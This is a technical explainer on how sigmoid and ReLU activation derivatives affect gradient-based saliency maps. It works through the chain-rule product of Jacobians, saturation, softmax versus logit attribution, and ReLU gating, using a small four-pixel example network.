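# How the derivatives of ReLU and sigmoid activations shape gradient-based saliency maps

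## Saliency maps and the chain rule through a layered network

A saliency map shows which pixels of an image most influence a neural network's output. The network is usually a classifier, which takes an image and returns one number for each possible class, such as "dog" or "bicycle". To draw the map, a user picks one of those numbers and calculates, for each pixel, how much the number would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. The larger the effect, the brighter the pixel appears in the map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced these maps for deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) still count them among the most widely used tools for interpreting such classifiers, but note that the maps are often noisy and unstable.

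The effect of a pixel on the output is a derivative, which the chain rule breaks into a product of the network's weights and the slopes of its activation function. The activation function is a simple curve that every unit in the network applies to its input. For a long time the usual choice was the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Most image classifiers later switched to the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The two functions have very different slopes, so a sigmoid network and a ReLU network with the same weights can produce different saliency maps of the same image.

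### What the layers compute

An image enters the network as a list of numbers x, with one number per pixel for a grey-scale image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour image. The network processes this list in layers of units. *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning* (Parr and Howard, 2018) describes the work of a unit in two steps. First, the unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias, which gives its pre-activation, z. Then it applies the activation function φ to z, which gives its output, h. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

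For a whole layer, the two steps are:

z_l = W_l h_(l−1) + b_l

h_l = φ(z_l)

Here l numbers the layers from 1 to L, and h_0 is the image x. Row i of the matrix W_l holds the weights of unit i, and b_l holds the biases. The function φ acts on each unit separately, so entry i of h_l depends only on entry i of z_l.

After layer L, the network computes one last weighted sum for each class, called the class's logit. Most classifiers then convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. A saliency map normally explains the logit rather than the probability, because the probability of "dog" can rise just from a fall in the logit of "cat". Bhusal and colleagues use the logit of the class that the network predicts, but a user can choose any other class. The score that the map explains is s =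 v^T h_L, where v lists the chosen class's output weights and v^T h_L is the sum of the products of matching entries in v and h_L. An output bias would shift the score by a constant and leave its derivatives unchanged.

### From derivatives to a map

The partial derivative ∂s/∂x_j is the rate at which the score s changes when pixel j changes and all the other pixels stay the same. If it equals 2, raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. The derivative describes only very small changes, so blacking out the pixel may have a quite different effect, because the slope can change along the way. The gradient of s is the list of these derivatives for all the pixels.

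For a grey-scale image, the saliency map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel. A colour image has three derivatives at each pixel, and the map shows the largest of their absolute values, so derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 for red, green and blue give a saliency of 0.7. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so a pixel that would lower the score if it became brighter looks the same as one that would raise it.

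A layer has many outputs, so its derivatives form a matrix, called the Jacobian, rather than a single gradient. The entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j. Parr and Howard give the example of the two functions 3x²y and 2x + y⁸, whose Jacobian has first row (6xy, 3x²) and second row (2, 8y⁷). Some texts use rows for inputs instead, which often causes confusion when comparing formulas. Jacobians make the chain rule simple. When one function feeds into another, the Jacobian of the combination is the product of the two Jacobians, as Clark shows in the lecture notes *Computing Neural Network Gradients*.

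### The Jacobian of one layer

Each layer computes a weighted sum and then applies an activation function, so its Jacobian is a product of two matrices. In the weighted sum, the pre-activation of unit i depends on the layer's jth input, h_j, only through the term W_ij h_j. Its derivative with respect to h_j is therefore W_ij, and the Jacobian of this step is the weight matrix W_l. The bias is constant, so its derivative is zero.

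The activation step is where the unit-by-unit rule matters. A small change to the third pre-activation moves the third output and no other. Every entry of the Jacobian off the main diagonal is therefore zero, and the entry on the diagonal for unit i is φ′(z_i), the slope of the activation function at that unit's pre-activation. This slope is the activation derivative. The Jacobian of the step is the diagonal matrix

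D_l = diag(φ′(z_l))

Softmax would not give a diagonal matrix, since each probability depends on all the logits at once.

The Jacobian of the full layer is D_l W_l. The diagonal matrix D_l multiplies each unit's row of weights in W_l by that unit's activation derivative. If the derivative is 1, the weights are unchanged. If it is 0, the entire row becomes zero, and small changes in the unit's inputs do not affect the score through that unit. *From Black-Box to White-Box*, a 2025 paper on neural network interpretability, derives the same matrix by fixing one input and showing that the layer approximately multiplies small disturbances around it by D_l W_l. The approximation is specific to that input because a different image has different pre-activations and therefore a different D_l.

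### The gradient of the score

Chaining all the layers together gives the derivatives of s as a row: v^T D_L W_L … D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1. Writing the gradient as a column, in the same shape as x, means transposing this product. Transposition reverses the order of the factors and leaves diagonal matrices as they are:

∇s = W_1^T D_1 W_2^T D_2 … W_L^T D_L v

The formula is also used outside work on saliency maps. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, use the product of the D and W matrices to study how a network's initial weights affect its learning speed. *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning* (2026) calls it the standard product form and requires the network to be differentiable at the input. If the activation function has a corner, this condition can fail only when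 a pre-activation lands exactly on the corner.

By the chain rule, a pixel's derivative is a sum over all routes from the pixel to the score that pass through one unit in each layer. Each route contributes the product of its weights and the activation derivatives of its units. If a unit's activation derivative is zero, every route through that unit contributes zero, however large the weights. Routes can also cancel each other because weights may be negative, so a pixel with many strong connections can still be dark in the map.

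### One backward pass

A product of matrices is the same whichever pair of factors is multiplied first, but the amount of work differs greatly. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 numbers) and a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, starting from the left means multiplying two large matrices, W_1^T D_1 and W_2^T, which takes about 150 billion multiplications. Starting from the right means multiplying a matrix by a vector at every step, which takes about 150 million in total.

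So the calculation runs from the score back towards the pixels. It begins with v, which holds the derivatives of the score with respect to the outputs of the last hidden layer. The derivative of the score with respect to a unit's output is called the backward signal at that unit. In each layer the procedure does two things:

1. It multiplies the backward signal at every unit by that unit's activation derivative φ′(z). This is all that D_l does, so a program never needs to build the matrix.
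2. It multiplies the resulting list by W_l^T, which gives the backward signal one layer closer to the image.

After layer 1 the backward signal has reached the pixels, and it is the gradient.

This is backpropagation, the procedure that also trains the network, except that training starts from an error measure and collects derivatives with respect to the weights. Its general form is called reverse-mode automatic differentiation. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, explains that this method suits functions with many inputs and few outputs, and a single score that depends on 150,528 numbers is an extreme case. According to Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, the full gradient often takes about four to five times as much computation as evaluating the function once. With the forward method, which works from the inputs to the output, the computation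 grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The backward method requires extra memory because the activation derivatives depend on the pre-activations, so the program must first run the image forward through the network and store the values of every layer.

Image classifiers usually use convolutional layers, in which each unit takes its inputs from a small window of the image and all the units of one feature map share the same weights. The formula still holds because a convolution is also multiplication by a matrix, one with many zeros and repeated entries. In *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, Dumoulin and Visin (2016) write out such a matrix for a three by three grid of weights that slides over an image of four by four pixels and produces four outputs. This W has four rows and sixteen columns. Of its 64 entries, 28 are zero and the other 36 are copies of nine weights.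 On the way back, the transposed matrix turns four backward signals into sixteen, one for each pixel. A corner pixel lies in one window and receives its signal from one unit, while each of the four central pixels lies in all four windows and receives the sum of four signals.

### Where the image enters the product

After training, the weights are the same for every image. The D matrices depend on the image because they contain the activation derivatives evaluated at the pre-activations, which vary with the image. In a network made only of weighted sums and activation functions, the image therefore affects the product only through these derivatives. The biases drop out of the formula during differentiation, but they still shift the pre-activations and so can change the derivatives in D.

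In a network with no activation functions, every D is the identity matrix and the gradient is W_1^T W_2^T … W_L^T v, so every image gets the same saliency map. For a single unit with weights w, which Bhusal and colleagues use in their analysis, the gradient is φ′(w^T x) w. The image affects this gradient only through the number φ′(w^T x), which makes the whole pattern w brighter or darker. With many units in a hidden layer, the gradient is a sum of many such patterns, each multiplied by its unit's activation derivative and by the backward signal at that unit. Different images produce different mixtures of these patterns, which makes each map specific to its image.

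Real classifiers often contain other steps whose matrices depend on the image. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, and the position of that value varies from image to image. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's values by their spread on the current image, and attention computes some of its mixing weights from the image. Average pooling, by contrast, multiplies by the same matrix for every image.

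### A network with four pixels

A very small network is enough to show how the activation derivatives affect a saliency map. Its input is a four-pixel image, x = (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5). It has one hidden layer with three units, A, B and C, output weights v = (1, −1, 1), and no biases.

| Hidden unit | Weights on pixels 1 to 4 | Pre-activation z | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4 | 1 |
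| B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | −1 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 × 0.5 = −1 | 1 |

Pixels 1 and 2 feed only unit A, pixel 3 feeds only B, and pixel 4 feeds only C, so there is exactly one route from each pixel to the score. The score is s = φ(4) − φ(0.5) + φ(−1). With a single hidden layer the product formula shrinks to W_1^T D_1 v, which gives

∇s = (3φ′(4), φ′(4), −φ′(0.5), −2φ′(−1))

Without an activation function, all the slopes would equal 1 and the saliency map would be (3, 1, 1, 2), determined by the weights alone. For any φ, the derivative for pixel 1 is three times that for pixel 2, because both pixels reach the score through unit A and share its slope. The brightness of pixels 3 and 4 relative to pixels 1 and 2 depends on the slope of φ at 4, 0.5 and −1.

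## Until about 2010: the sigmoid Jacobian and the effect of saturation

Until about 2010 the usual activation function was the sigmoid, most often in its logistic form:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid equals 0.5 at z = 0, and its curve is almost flat far from zero in either direction. A unit in the flat range is saturated, meaning that its output barely changes when its pre-activation changes slightly, although the unit may matter a great deal to the score.

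### The slope of the sigmoid

The derivative follows from the chain rule, with σ(z) written as (1 + e^(−z))^(−1):

σ′(z) = −(1 + e^(−z))^(−2) × (−e^(−z)) = e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z))²

This fraction is the product of 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z)). These two add up to 1, and one of them is σ(z), so the other must be 1 − σ(z). Therefore

σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z))

A unit with output h has slope h(1 − h), so a program can calculate the slope from the output alone.

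The slope h(1 − h) equals 1/4 − (h − 1/2)², so it is never more than 1/4, which it reaches at h = 1/2, where the pre-activation z is 0. The slope is the same at z and −z. When z is far from zero, the slope is close to e^(−|z|), so moving z another unit away from zero divides it by about 2.7.

| Pre-activation z | Output σ(z) | Slope σ′(z) | Slope as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 100% |
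| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.018% |

The sigmoid's slope is never zero mathematically, but it can be in 32-bit arithmetic. The largest 32-bit number below 1 is 1 − 2^(−24). When z exceeds 25 ln 2, or about 17.3, 1 − σ(z) is less than half the gap between that number and 1, so σ(z) rounds to 1. The factor 1 − σ(z) is then exactly zero, and so is the slope. A program that evaluates 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) step by step gets a zero slope slightly earlier, at about 16.6, because the denominator rounds to 1. When z is large and negative, σ(z) is a tiny number that the 32-bit format can store accurately, so the slope stays above zero until z is somewhere below −87.

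### Two effects on the gradient

For a sigmoid layer, the diagonal matrix D_l in the product formula holds the value h(1 − h) for each unit. Let c_l be the largest of these slopes in layer l, and write D_l = c_l R_l. The diagonal matrix R_l then holds each unit's slope as a fraction of the largest one in its layer. The numbers c_l can move to the front of the product:

∇s = (c_1 c_2 … c_L) × W_1^T R_1 W_2^T R_2 … W_L^T R_L v

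The scalar in front multiplies every pixel's derivative by the same amount, so it changes the size of the gradient but not its pattern. The R matrices change the pattern because they weaken some units' contributions more than others.

### Shrinkage with depth

Each c_l is at most 1/4, so the activation derivatives of ten layers multiply the gradient by at most 4^(−10), about one millionth. Researchers first studied this shrinkage as an obstacle to training. *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* (Hochreiter, 1998) built on a 1991 diploma thesis. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and applies the same weights at every step, so a derivative across many steps is a product of many factors, as it is across the layers of a deep network.

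Each step back along a single route multiplies the signal by the weight w and the slope at the receiving unit. For a sigmoid unit, this factor is below 1 whenever w is between −4 and 4. If all the factors are below 1, the contribution of even the strongest route shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Hochreiter showed that larger weights do not prevent this, because they also push units into saturation. For a unit with a single input of 1 and no bias, the factor is wσ′(w), which peaks at about 0.22 near w = 1.5, then falls to 0.07 at w = 4 and 0.0005 at w = 10. A bias can bring the pre-activation back to zero, but only for some inputs.

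In training, this shrinkage leaves the early layers with very small corrections. A higher learning rate does not help, as Hochreiter noted, because it enlarges all the corrections and leaves their ratios unchanged. A saliency map depends only on the ratios between the pixels' derivatives. Every pixel enters a plain layered network at layer 1, so every pixel's derivative contains the same factor c_1 c_2 … c_L, which cancels when the program drawing the map divides all the values by the largest one, as it usually does. Derivatives of 0.000002 and 0.000001 therefore give the same picture as 2 and 1. The picture loses accuracy only if the values become too small to store accurately. In 32-bit arithmetic that limit is 2^(−126), which slopes of 1/4 alone would take 63 layers to reach.

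The cancellation fails when inputs enter at different depths. In a map of a sequence read by a recurrent network, the early items look darker simply because their signals pass through more steps. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, studied a task in which a network had to sort sequences into two classes by their first few values, and the rest was noise. The test network was a single unit that fed its output back to itself through tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Training succeeded less often as the sequences grew longer.

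Bengio and colleagues also proved that the difficulty is general. If a network stores information so firmly that later noise cannot erase it, the derivative of its later state with respect to its earlier state shrinks exponentially with time. A follow-up, *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*, traced the difficulty to the product of Jacobians. Both papers were about training, but the result also matters for explanation because the values that decide the class can have derivatives close to zero. A large change to one of these values could reverse the stored information even though a small change would leave it intact.

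### Uneven saturation

Rescaling does not undo the effect of the R matrices. A unit at z = 5 has a slope about 38 times smaller than a unit at z = 0. If the two have weights of the same size and receive the same backward signal, the unit at z = 0 contributes about 38 times as much to the gradient. At z = 10 the ratio is about 5,500. The same holds for units saturated near an output of 0, since the slope at −5 equals the slope at 5. A sigmoid map therefore highlights pixels that feed units near z = 0 more strongly than pixels that feed saturated units.

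Depth makes the imbalance worse. The sigmoid's slope at z = 2 is 42% of its maximum, so a path through three units at z = 2 contributes only 7% as much to the gradient as a path with the same weights through three units at z = 0.

In the four-pixel network, units A, B and C have pre-activations 4, 0.5 and −1. Their outputs are 0.982, 0.622 and 0.269, so their slopes are:

- A: 0.982 × 0.018 = 0.0177
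- B: 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.2350
- C: 0.269 × 0.731 = 0.1966

Putting these slopes into the formula (3φ′(4), φ′(4), −φ′(0.5), −2φ′(−1)) gives

∇s = (0.053, 0.018, −0.235, −0.393)

Without an activation function, pixel 1 was the brightest, with a saliency of 3 compared with 2 for pixel 4. With the sigmoid, pixel 4 is more than seven times as bright as pixel 1. Pixel 1 is nearly dark, although it has the largest weight in the network and feeds the most strongly activated unit.

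Blacking out one pixel at a time shows what the map misses. The table compares the change that the derivative predicts with the actual change in score:

| Pixel set to 0 | Estimate from the derivative | Actual change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.053 | −0.251 |
| 2 | −0.018 | −0.029 |
| 3 | +0.118 | +0.122 |
| 4 | +0.197 | +0.231 |

Removing pixel 1 changes the score more than removing any other pixel, yet the map ranks it third. The estimate for pixel 1 is poor because the slope of unit A rises from 0.018 to 0.197 as its pre-activation falls from 4 to 1. The estimates for pixels 3 and 4 are much closer because units B and C stay on the steep part of the curve. The derivative with respect to pixel 1 is still correct, because a slight change in the pixel's brightness would have little effect on the score.

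The map also changes with the brightness of the whole image. Doubling every pixel doubles the pre-activations to 8, 1 and −2 and gives the gradient (0.001, 0.0003, −0.197, −0.210). Pixel 4 is now about 200 times as bright as pixel 1 in the map, although the weights and the relative pixel values are the same. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) criticised gradient-based explanations partly because sigmoid and tanh units have almost no gradient at very high or low inputs, even when those inputs are significant. Its method is one of several from 2016 and 2017 that use other means to give credit to pixels whose gradient is small for this reason.

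### Saturation in trained networks

How much of this happens in practice depends on where training leaves the pre-activations. Glorot and Bengio measured this in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010). They trained classifiers with one to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each, on tasks that included recognising triangles, parallelograms and ellipses in artificial 32 by 32 pixel images. During training, they recorded every layer's outputs on the same 300 test images.

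In a sigmoid network with four hidden layers, the outputs of the last hidden layer quickly fell to almost 0, while the average outputs of the other hidden layers stayed above 0.5. The last hidden layer stayed saturated until about epoch 100, then slowly recovered while the first hidden layer began to saturate. In a network with five hidden layers, the last one never recovered.

Glorot and Bengio's proposed explanation is that the hidden layers do not yet compute anything useful early in training, so the network predicts better when its output depends on the output layer's biases rather than on those layers. Training therefore pushes the last hidden layer's outputs towards 0. A sigmoid unit saturates when its output is near 0, and the backward signal becomes too weak to improve the layers below. A tanh unit does not have this problem because its slope is steepest at an output of 0, where it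 equals 1. The explanation fits the finding that sigmoid networks did not get stuck if their layers had first been trained on unlabelled data, since their lower layers were useful from the start.

The gradients in these networks were small even before any units saturated. At each layer, the initial weights reduced the variance of the backward signal to about a third, and sigmoid slopes of about 1/4 reduced it by a further factor of 16. The signal's typical size therefore shrank by a factor of about seven per layer, or about 2,300 over four layers. Rescaling the saliency map for display can cancel this shrinkage.

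Saturation of the last hidden layer affects a map in the same way if it weakens all the layer's units equally. If the units' outputs differ, the map's pattern also changes, because the slope at an output of 0.01 is 0.0099, about ten times the slope at 0.001. Glorot and Bengio showed that the conditions for distorted maps arose in training, but they did not draw saliency maps, so they did not show how distorted the maps were.

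The tanh networks also saturated, starting with the first hidden layer and moving up one layer at a time. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z). At z = 0 it is four times as large as the sigmoid's, but it falls faster, to 0.07 at z = 2 and 0.0013 at z = 4.

### A sigmoid at the output

Networks that answer a yes-or-no question often turn a single score s into a probability p = σ(s). A user can then explain either s or p. For the probability, the chain rule adds one more sigmoid slope:

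∇p = p(1 − p) ∇s

At p = 0.999 the extra factor is 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.000999, so the gradient of the probability is about a thousand times smaller than the gradient of the score. Since the factor is the same for every pixel, the two maps look identical after rescaling.

The difference matters when someone compares or averages the gradients of several images without rescaling them. An image with p = 0.5 has the factor 0.25, so it counts about 250 times as much as an image with p = 0.999 whose gradient is equally large before the sigmoid factor is applied. If s is so large that p rounds to exactly 1, the computed map is entirely black and rescaling cannot restore it.

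### Softmax and the other classes

For logits s_1, s_2, …, softmax gives class c the probability p_c = e^(s_c) / Σ_k e^(s_k). Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out its derivatives with the quotient rule. Raising class c's own logit increases both the numerator and the denominator of p_c, which gives p_c − p_c², or p_c(1 − p_c). Raising the logit of another class k increases only the denominator, which gives −p_c p_k. As a matrix, these derivatives are

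J = diag(p) − p p^T

Because of the entries off the diagonal, the gradient of class c's probability is a mixture of the gradients of all the logits:

∇p_c = p_c(1 − p_c) ∇s_c − Σ_(k≠c) p_c p_k ∇s_k

Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.999, "wolf" 0.0009 and "cat" 0.0001. The row of J for "dog" is then (0.000999, −0.000899, −0.0001). Now take two pixels, one on the animal's fur, which raises the dog and wolf logits equally, and one on its collar, which raises only the dog logit:

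| Derivative of | Fur pixel | Collar pixel |
|---|---|---|
| dog logit | 2 | 1 |
| wolf logit | 2 | 0 |
| cat logit | 0 | 0 |
| dog probability | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |

The fur pixel is twice as bright as the collar pixel in the map of the dog logit, but only a fifth as bright in the map of the dog probability. The fur is strong evidence for "dog" but hardly helps to tell a dog from a wolf.

It may seem surprising that "wolf" matters so much with a probability below 0.1%. Taking the factor p_c(1 − p_c) out of the whole expression shows why:

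∇p_c = p_c(1 − p_c) × (∇s_c − Σ_(k≠c) α_k ∇s_k), where α_k = p_k / (1 − p_c)

The weights α_k add up to 1 however confident the network is. Here "wolf" has weight 0.9 and "cat" has weight 0.1, because they split the remaining probability nine to one. As the network becomes more confident, the common factor shrinks, but the comparison with the other classes does not. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, describe this weighted contrast as the central idea of Wang and Wang's 2022 paper. *Why Not Other Classes?* argues that a map for a single class can highlight features that count equally for other classes.

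### The choice between logit and probability

Most methods explain the logit, according to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), but the choice "remains debated". One reason to use the logit is that the gradient of the probability shrinks when a prediction is very confident. Shrikumar and colleagues recommended using the value before the final sigmoid or softmax for this reason. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, also excluded softmax from their main experiments because it can add saturation.

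This argument is weaker for a single map, because rescaling cancels the common factor p_c(1 − p_c). It becomes serious when a method adds gradients from several inputs, or when rounding affects the gradient. If p_c rounds to exactly 1, the class's own term in the softmax gradient becomes zero, while the tiny terms for the other classes remain nonzero. The rescaled map for "dog" would then show only the pixels that affect the scores for "wolf" and "cat".

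The logit also avoids the ambiguity mentioned earlier, that a pixel can raise the probability of "dog" merely by lowering another class's logit. This is a reason to prefer the logit when trying to find what the network uses as evidence for a dog.

Lerma and Lucas nevertheless favour the probability in general, since the network's training depends on its logits only through the probabilities. Adding the same quantity t to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if t varies from image to image. This adds the gradient of t to every logit map but doesn't affect the probability maps, so two networks could give the same probabilities for every image but have completely different logit maps. Lerma and Lucas make an exception for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, which may do better with logits. Shrikumar and colleagues had dealt with the shared quantity differently,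 by subtracting the average of the corresponding weights for all classes from each weight into a logit. This removes any effect that is equal for every class without changing the softmax output.

Experiments show that the two kinds of map measure different things. Eriksson and colleagues tested nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by changing each pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient's sign. Using the gradient of the correct class's logit raised that logit, while using the weighted contrast, which has the same pattern as the gradient of the probability, raised the probability and the accuracy.

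They also tested Grad-CAM, which produces coarser maps from gradients at a late convolutional layer, on photographs of 200 bird species. They chose images for which the network assigned the second-ranked species a probability above 0.1. On average, that species had a 0.288 share of the top two species' combined probability. Blurring everything except the areas that the map marked as favouring the second species raised this share to 0.461 with logit maps and to 0.759 with probability maps. The numbers closely matched the original study's, although the maps looked different.

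A saliency method can keep the comparison between classes without the weak signal. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) explains the difference between one class's logit and the mean, maximum or log-sum-exp of the others. With log-sum-exp, this difference is log(p_c / (1 − p_c)), the log-odds of the class. Its gradient, ∇s_c − Σ_(k≠c) α_k ∇s_k, is the probability gradient without the factor p_c(1 − p_c), so it has the same pattern but is about a thousand times larger at p_c = 0.999.

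Whichever of these a user chooses, saturation in the hidden layers remains. The four-pixel network's map was computed from the score before any final sigmoid, and pixel 1 was still nearly dark. A logit can also level off in large networks. Miglani and colleagues tracked an image classifier's logit for "harvester" as a plain grey picture gradually turned into a photograph of a harvester. Nearly all of the rise came in the first third of the change. The logit then stayed almost constant up to the finished photograph, where an ordinary saliency map takes its gradient.

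### Explanation vectors

In 2009, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed explaining a single prediction with the gradient of the class probability (*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*). They called this gradient the explanation vector and applied it to several kinds of classifier, but not to a deep sigmoid network. Four years later, Simonyan and colleagues introduced saliency maps for deep classifiers.

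One test used handwritten digits of 16 by 16 pixels and a support vector machine that separated twos from eights. This classifier gave only a label, which has no useful derivative, so Baehrens and colleagues built a second classifier that imitated it and gave probabilities. Their labels differed on only 2% of the test images. The researchers drew each explanation vector as an image, with black for negative values and white for positive. For many of the twos, the image showed the strokes that would turn the digit into an eight.

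Another test used a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model that passes its output f through an S-shaped curve to obtain a probability. The gradient of that probability contains the factor exp(−f² / (2(1 + v))), where v is the model's variance at the input. Like p(1 − p) for a sigmoid, this factor shrinks the explanation vector when the model is very confident. The model used counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether chemical compounds cause mutations. For nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations, the gradients were mostly positive, in agreement with established chemistry.

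Baehrens and colleagues also considered what to do when the derivative is zero. Their example has three clusters of points in a row, with the middle cluster in a different class from the outer two. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at the cluster's centre, so the gradient there is zero, although moving far enough to the left or right would change the class. They suggested using the second derivatives in this case. These show that the horizontal direction matters, but not whether left or right is the better explanation, since both lead to another class.

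If the probability is flat over a whole region, both the first and second derivatives are zero, and the paper acknowledges that this method then gives no meaningful explanation. It suggests approximating the classifier with a smoother model that averages over a wider neighbourhood, and so can still have a slope at points not too far from the boundary between classes.

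## From 2010: the ReLU Jacobian and the effect of the zero region

Between 2010 and 2012, three papers persuaded most builders of image networks to replace the sigmoid with ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for a pre-activation z. *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Nair and Hinton, 2010) compared rectified units with binary units, whose probability of switching on is the sigmoid of z. On a task of recognising toy animals, people and vehicles in cluttered pictures, networks with two hidden layers and random starting weights had an error rate of 17.6% with rectified units and 23.6% with binary units.

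Nair and Hinton derived the rectified unit by adding up infinitely many copies of one sigmoid unit, all with the same weights but with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. The sum is very close to log(1 + e^z), a smooth curve that max(0, z) approximates. Every copy saturates, but at any positive z some copy is near its threshold and therefore steep. At z = 4 the slope of a standard sigmoid is 0.018, while the slopes of all the copies add up to about 0.98.

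*Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) then compared ReLU and tanh networks with two or three hidden layers on four image tasks. When training started from random weights, the ReLU networks made fewer errors on all four. In 2012, AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced AlexNet, reported that ReLU networks trained several times faster than equivalent tanh networks, and that experiments on such a large network would have been impossible without this speedup.

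### A gate for each unit

For positive z, ReLU returns z itself, so its slope is 1. For negative z it returns 0 whatever the exact value, so its slope is 0:

φ′(z) = 1 if z > 0, and 0 if z < 0

The slope works as a gate. An open gate passes the backward signal through the unit unchanged, and a closed gate stops it. The Jacobian of the activation step is a diagonal matrix of these gates, G_l = diag(g_l), where every entry of g_l is 0 or 1. In the product formula, G takes the place of D:

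∇s = W_1^T G_1 W_2^T G_2 … W_L^T G_L v

In the four-pixel network, units A, B and C have pre-activations 4, 0.5 and −1, so their gates are 1, 1 and 0. Substituting these gates for the φ′ terms in (3φ′(4), φ′(4), −φ′(0.5), −2φ′(−1)) gives the gradient (3, 1, −1, 0).

The gradient is therefore the same as that of a linear network with the inactive units removed. Only the sign of the pre-activation matters, so a unit at z = 0.01 passes on as much of the backward signal as a unit at z = 100.

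The largest slope in a ReLU layer is 1 as long as at least one unit is active, so the shrinkage with depth caused by sigmoid slopes disappears. The weights can still shrink or enlarge the gradient. Each path from a pixel to the score contributes the full product of its weights if every unit along it is active, and nothing otherwise.

In many networks most routes contribute nothing. Glorot and colleagues found that about half of the hidden units output exactly zero when the weights are random. After training with a penalty that encouraged zeros, an average of 68.0% to 83.4% of them output zero, depending on the task. A route is open only if all its units are open, so in a fully connected network the share of open routes is the product of the layers' shares of open units. With three layers, one route in eight is open if half the units in each layer are open, and fewer than one in 200 if 16.6%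 are, which was the average for handwritten digits.

To test whether so many closed gates might harm training by blocking the backward signal, Glorot and colleagues also trained networks with softplus, log(1 + e^z), whose slope is never zero. On the pictures of toys, starting from random weights, the softplus networks had an error rate of 17.68%. As the researchers gradually sharpened the curve towards ReLU, the error fell steadily to 16.40%. They suggested that closed gates do no harm as long as some routes through each layer stay open.

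If a ReLU unit outputs zero for every training image, its incoming weights receive no gradient, so training cannot reactivate it through those weights. The unit also adds nothing to the saliency map of any of those images. In AlexNet, many biases started at 1, which gave the units positive pre-activations early in training.

### The slope at exactly zero

ReLU has no derivative at z = 0 because its slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. Convex analysis uses a subgradient instead, which is the slope of any straight line that touches the curve at that point and never rises above it. The line gz stays on or below max(0, z) for positive z when g ≤ 1 and for negative z when g ≥ 0, so every number from 0 to 1 is a subgradient of ReLU at zero.

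Software has to choose a value for the derivative at 0. Nair and Hinton already used 0, and so do the main libraries. PyTorch's documentation gives a general rule for convex functions, which is to use the subgradient closest to zero. JAX's documentation defines the derivative of ReLU at 0 as 0.

Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021) examined whether the value chosen for ReLU’(0) matters in *Numerical influence of ReLU’(0) on backpropagation*. In exact arithmetic it almost never does, because the weight settings where it changes the gradient have zero volume in the space of all settings. A network with random starting weights and a random step size has zero probability of reaching one of these settings during training.

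Computers round numbers, which can turn a tiny pre-activation into an exact zero. Bertoin and colleagues trained two copies of a network on handwritten digits, with the same starting weights and the same batches of images. One copy used a ReLU slope of 0 at zero and the other a slope of 1. Their weights were identical until step 65, when a pre-activation came out as exactly zero, and diverged from then on. A repeat run with slope 0 matched the first exactly, which ruled out other causes.

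The choice of slope at zero had no effect in 64-bit arithmetic and a systematic effect in 16-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, which is the usual precision, it mattered for between 10% and 90% of weight settings. These figures overstate the risk for a single saliency map, because a weight setting counts as affected if the gradient changes for any of the training data. The effects can add up over a whole training run. On ImageNet, a slope of 0 gave a test accuracy more than 10 points higher than a slope of 1, though Bertoin and colleagues made only two runs. Batch normalisation, which rescales pre-activations during training, weakened the effect considerably.

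The computed slope at zero depends partly on how a programmer writes the function. The expression z + ReLU(−z) equals ReLU(z) for every z. But at z = 0, a library that uses slope 0 for ReLU calculates a slope of 1 for this expression, since the first term contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. Bertoin and colleagues used this kind of rewriting to produce any slope they wanted without changing the library.

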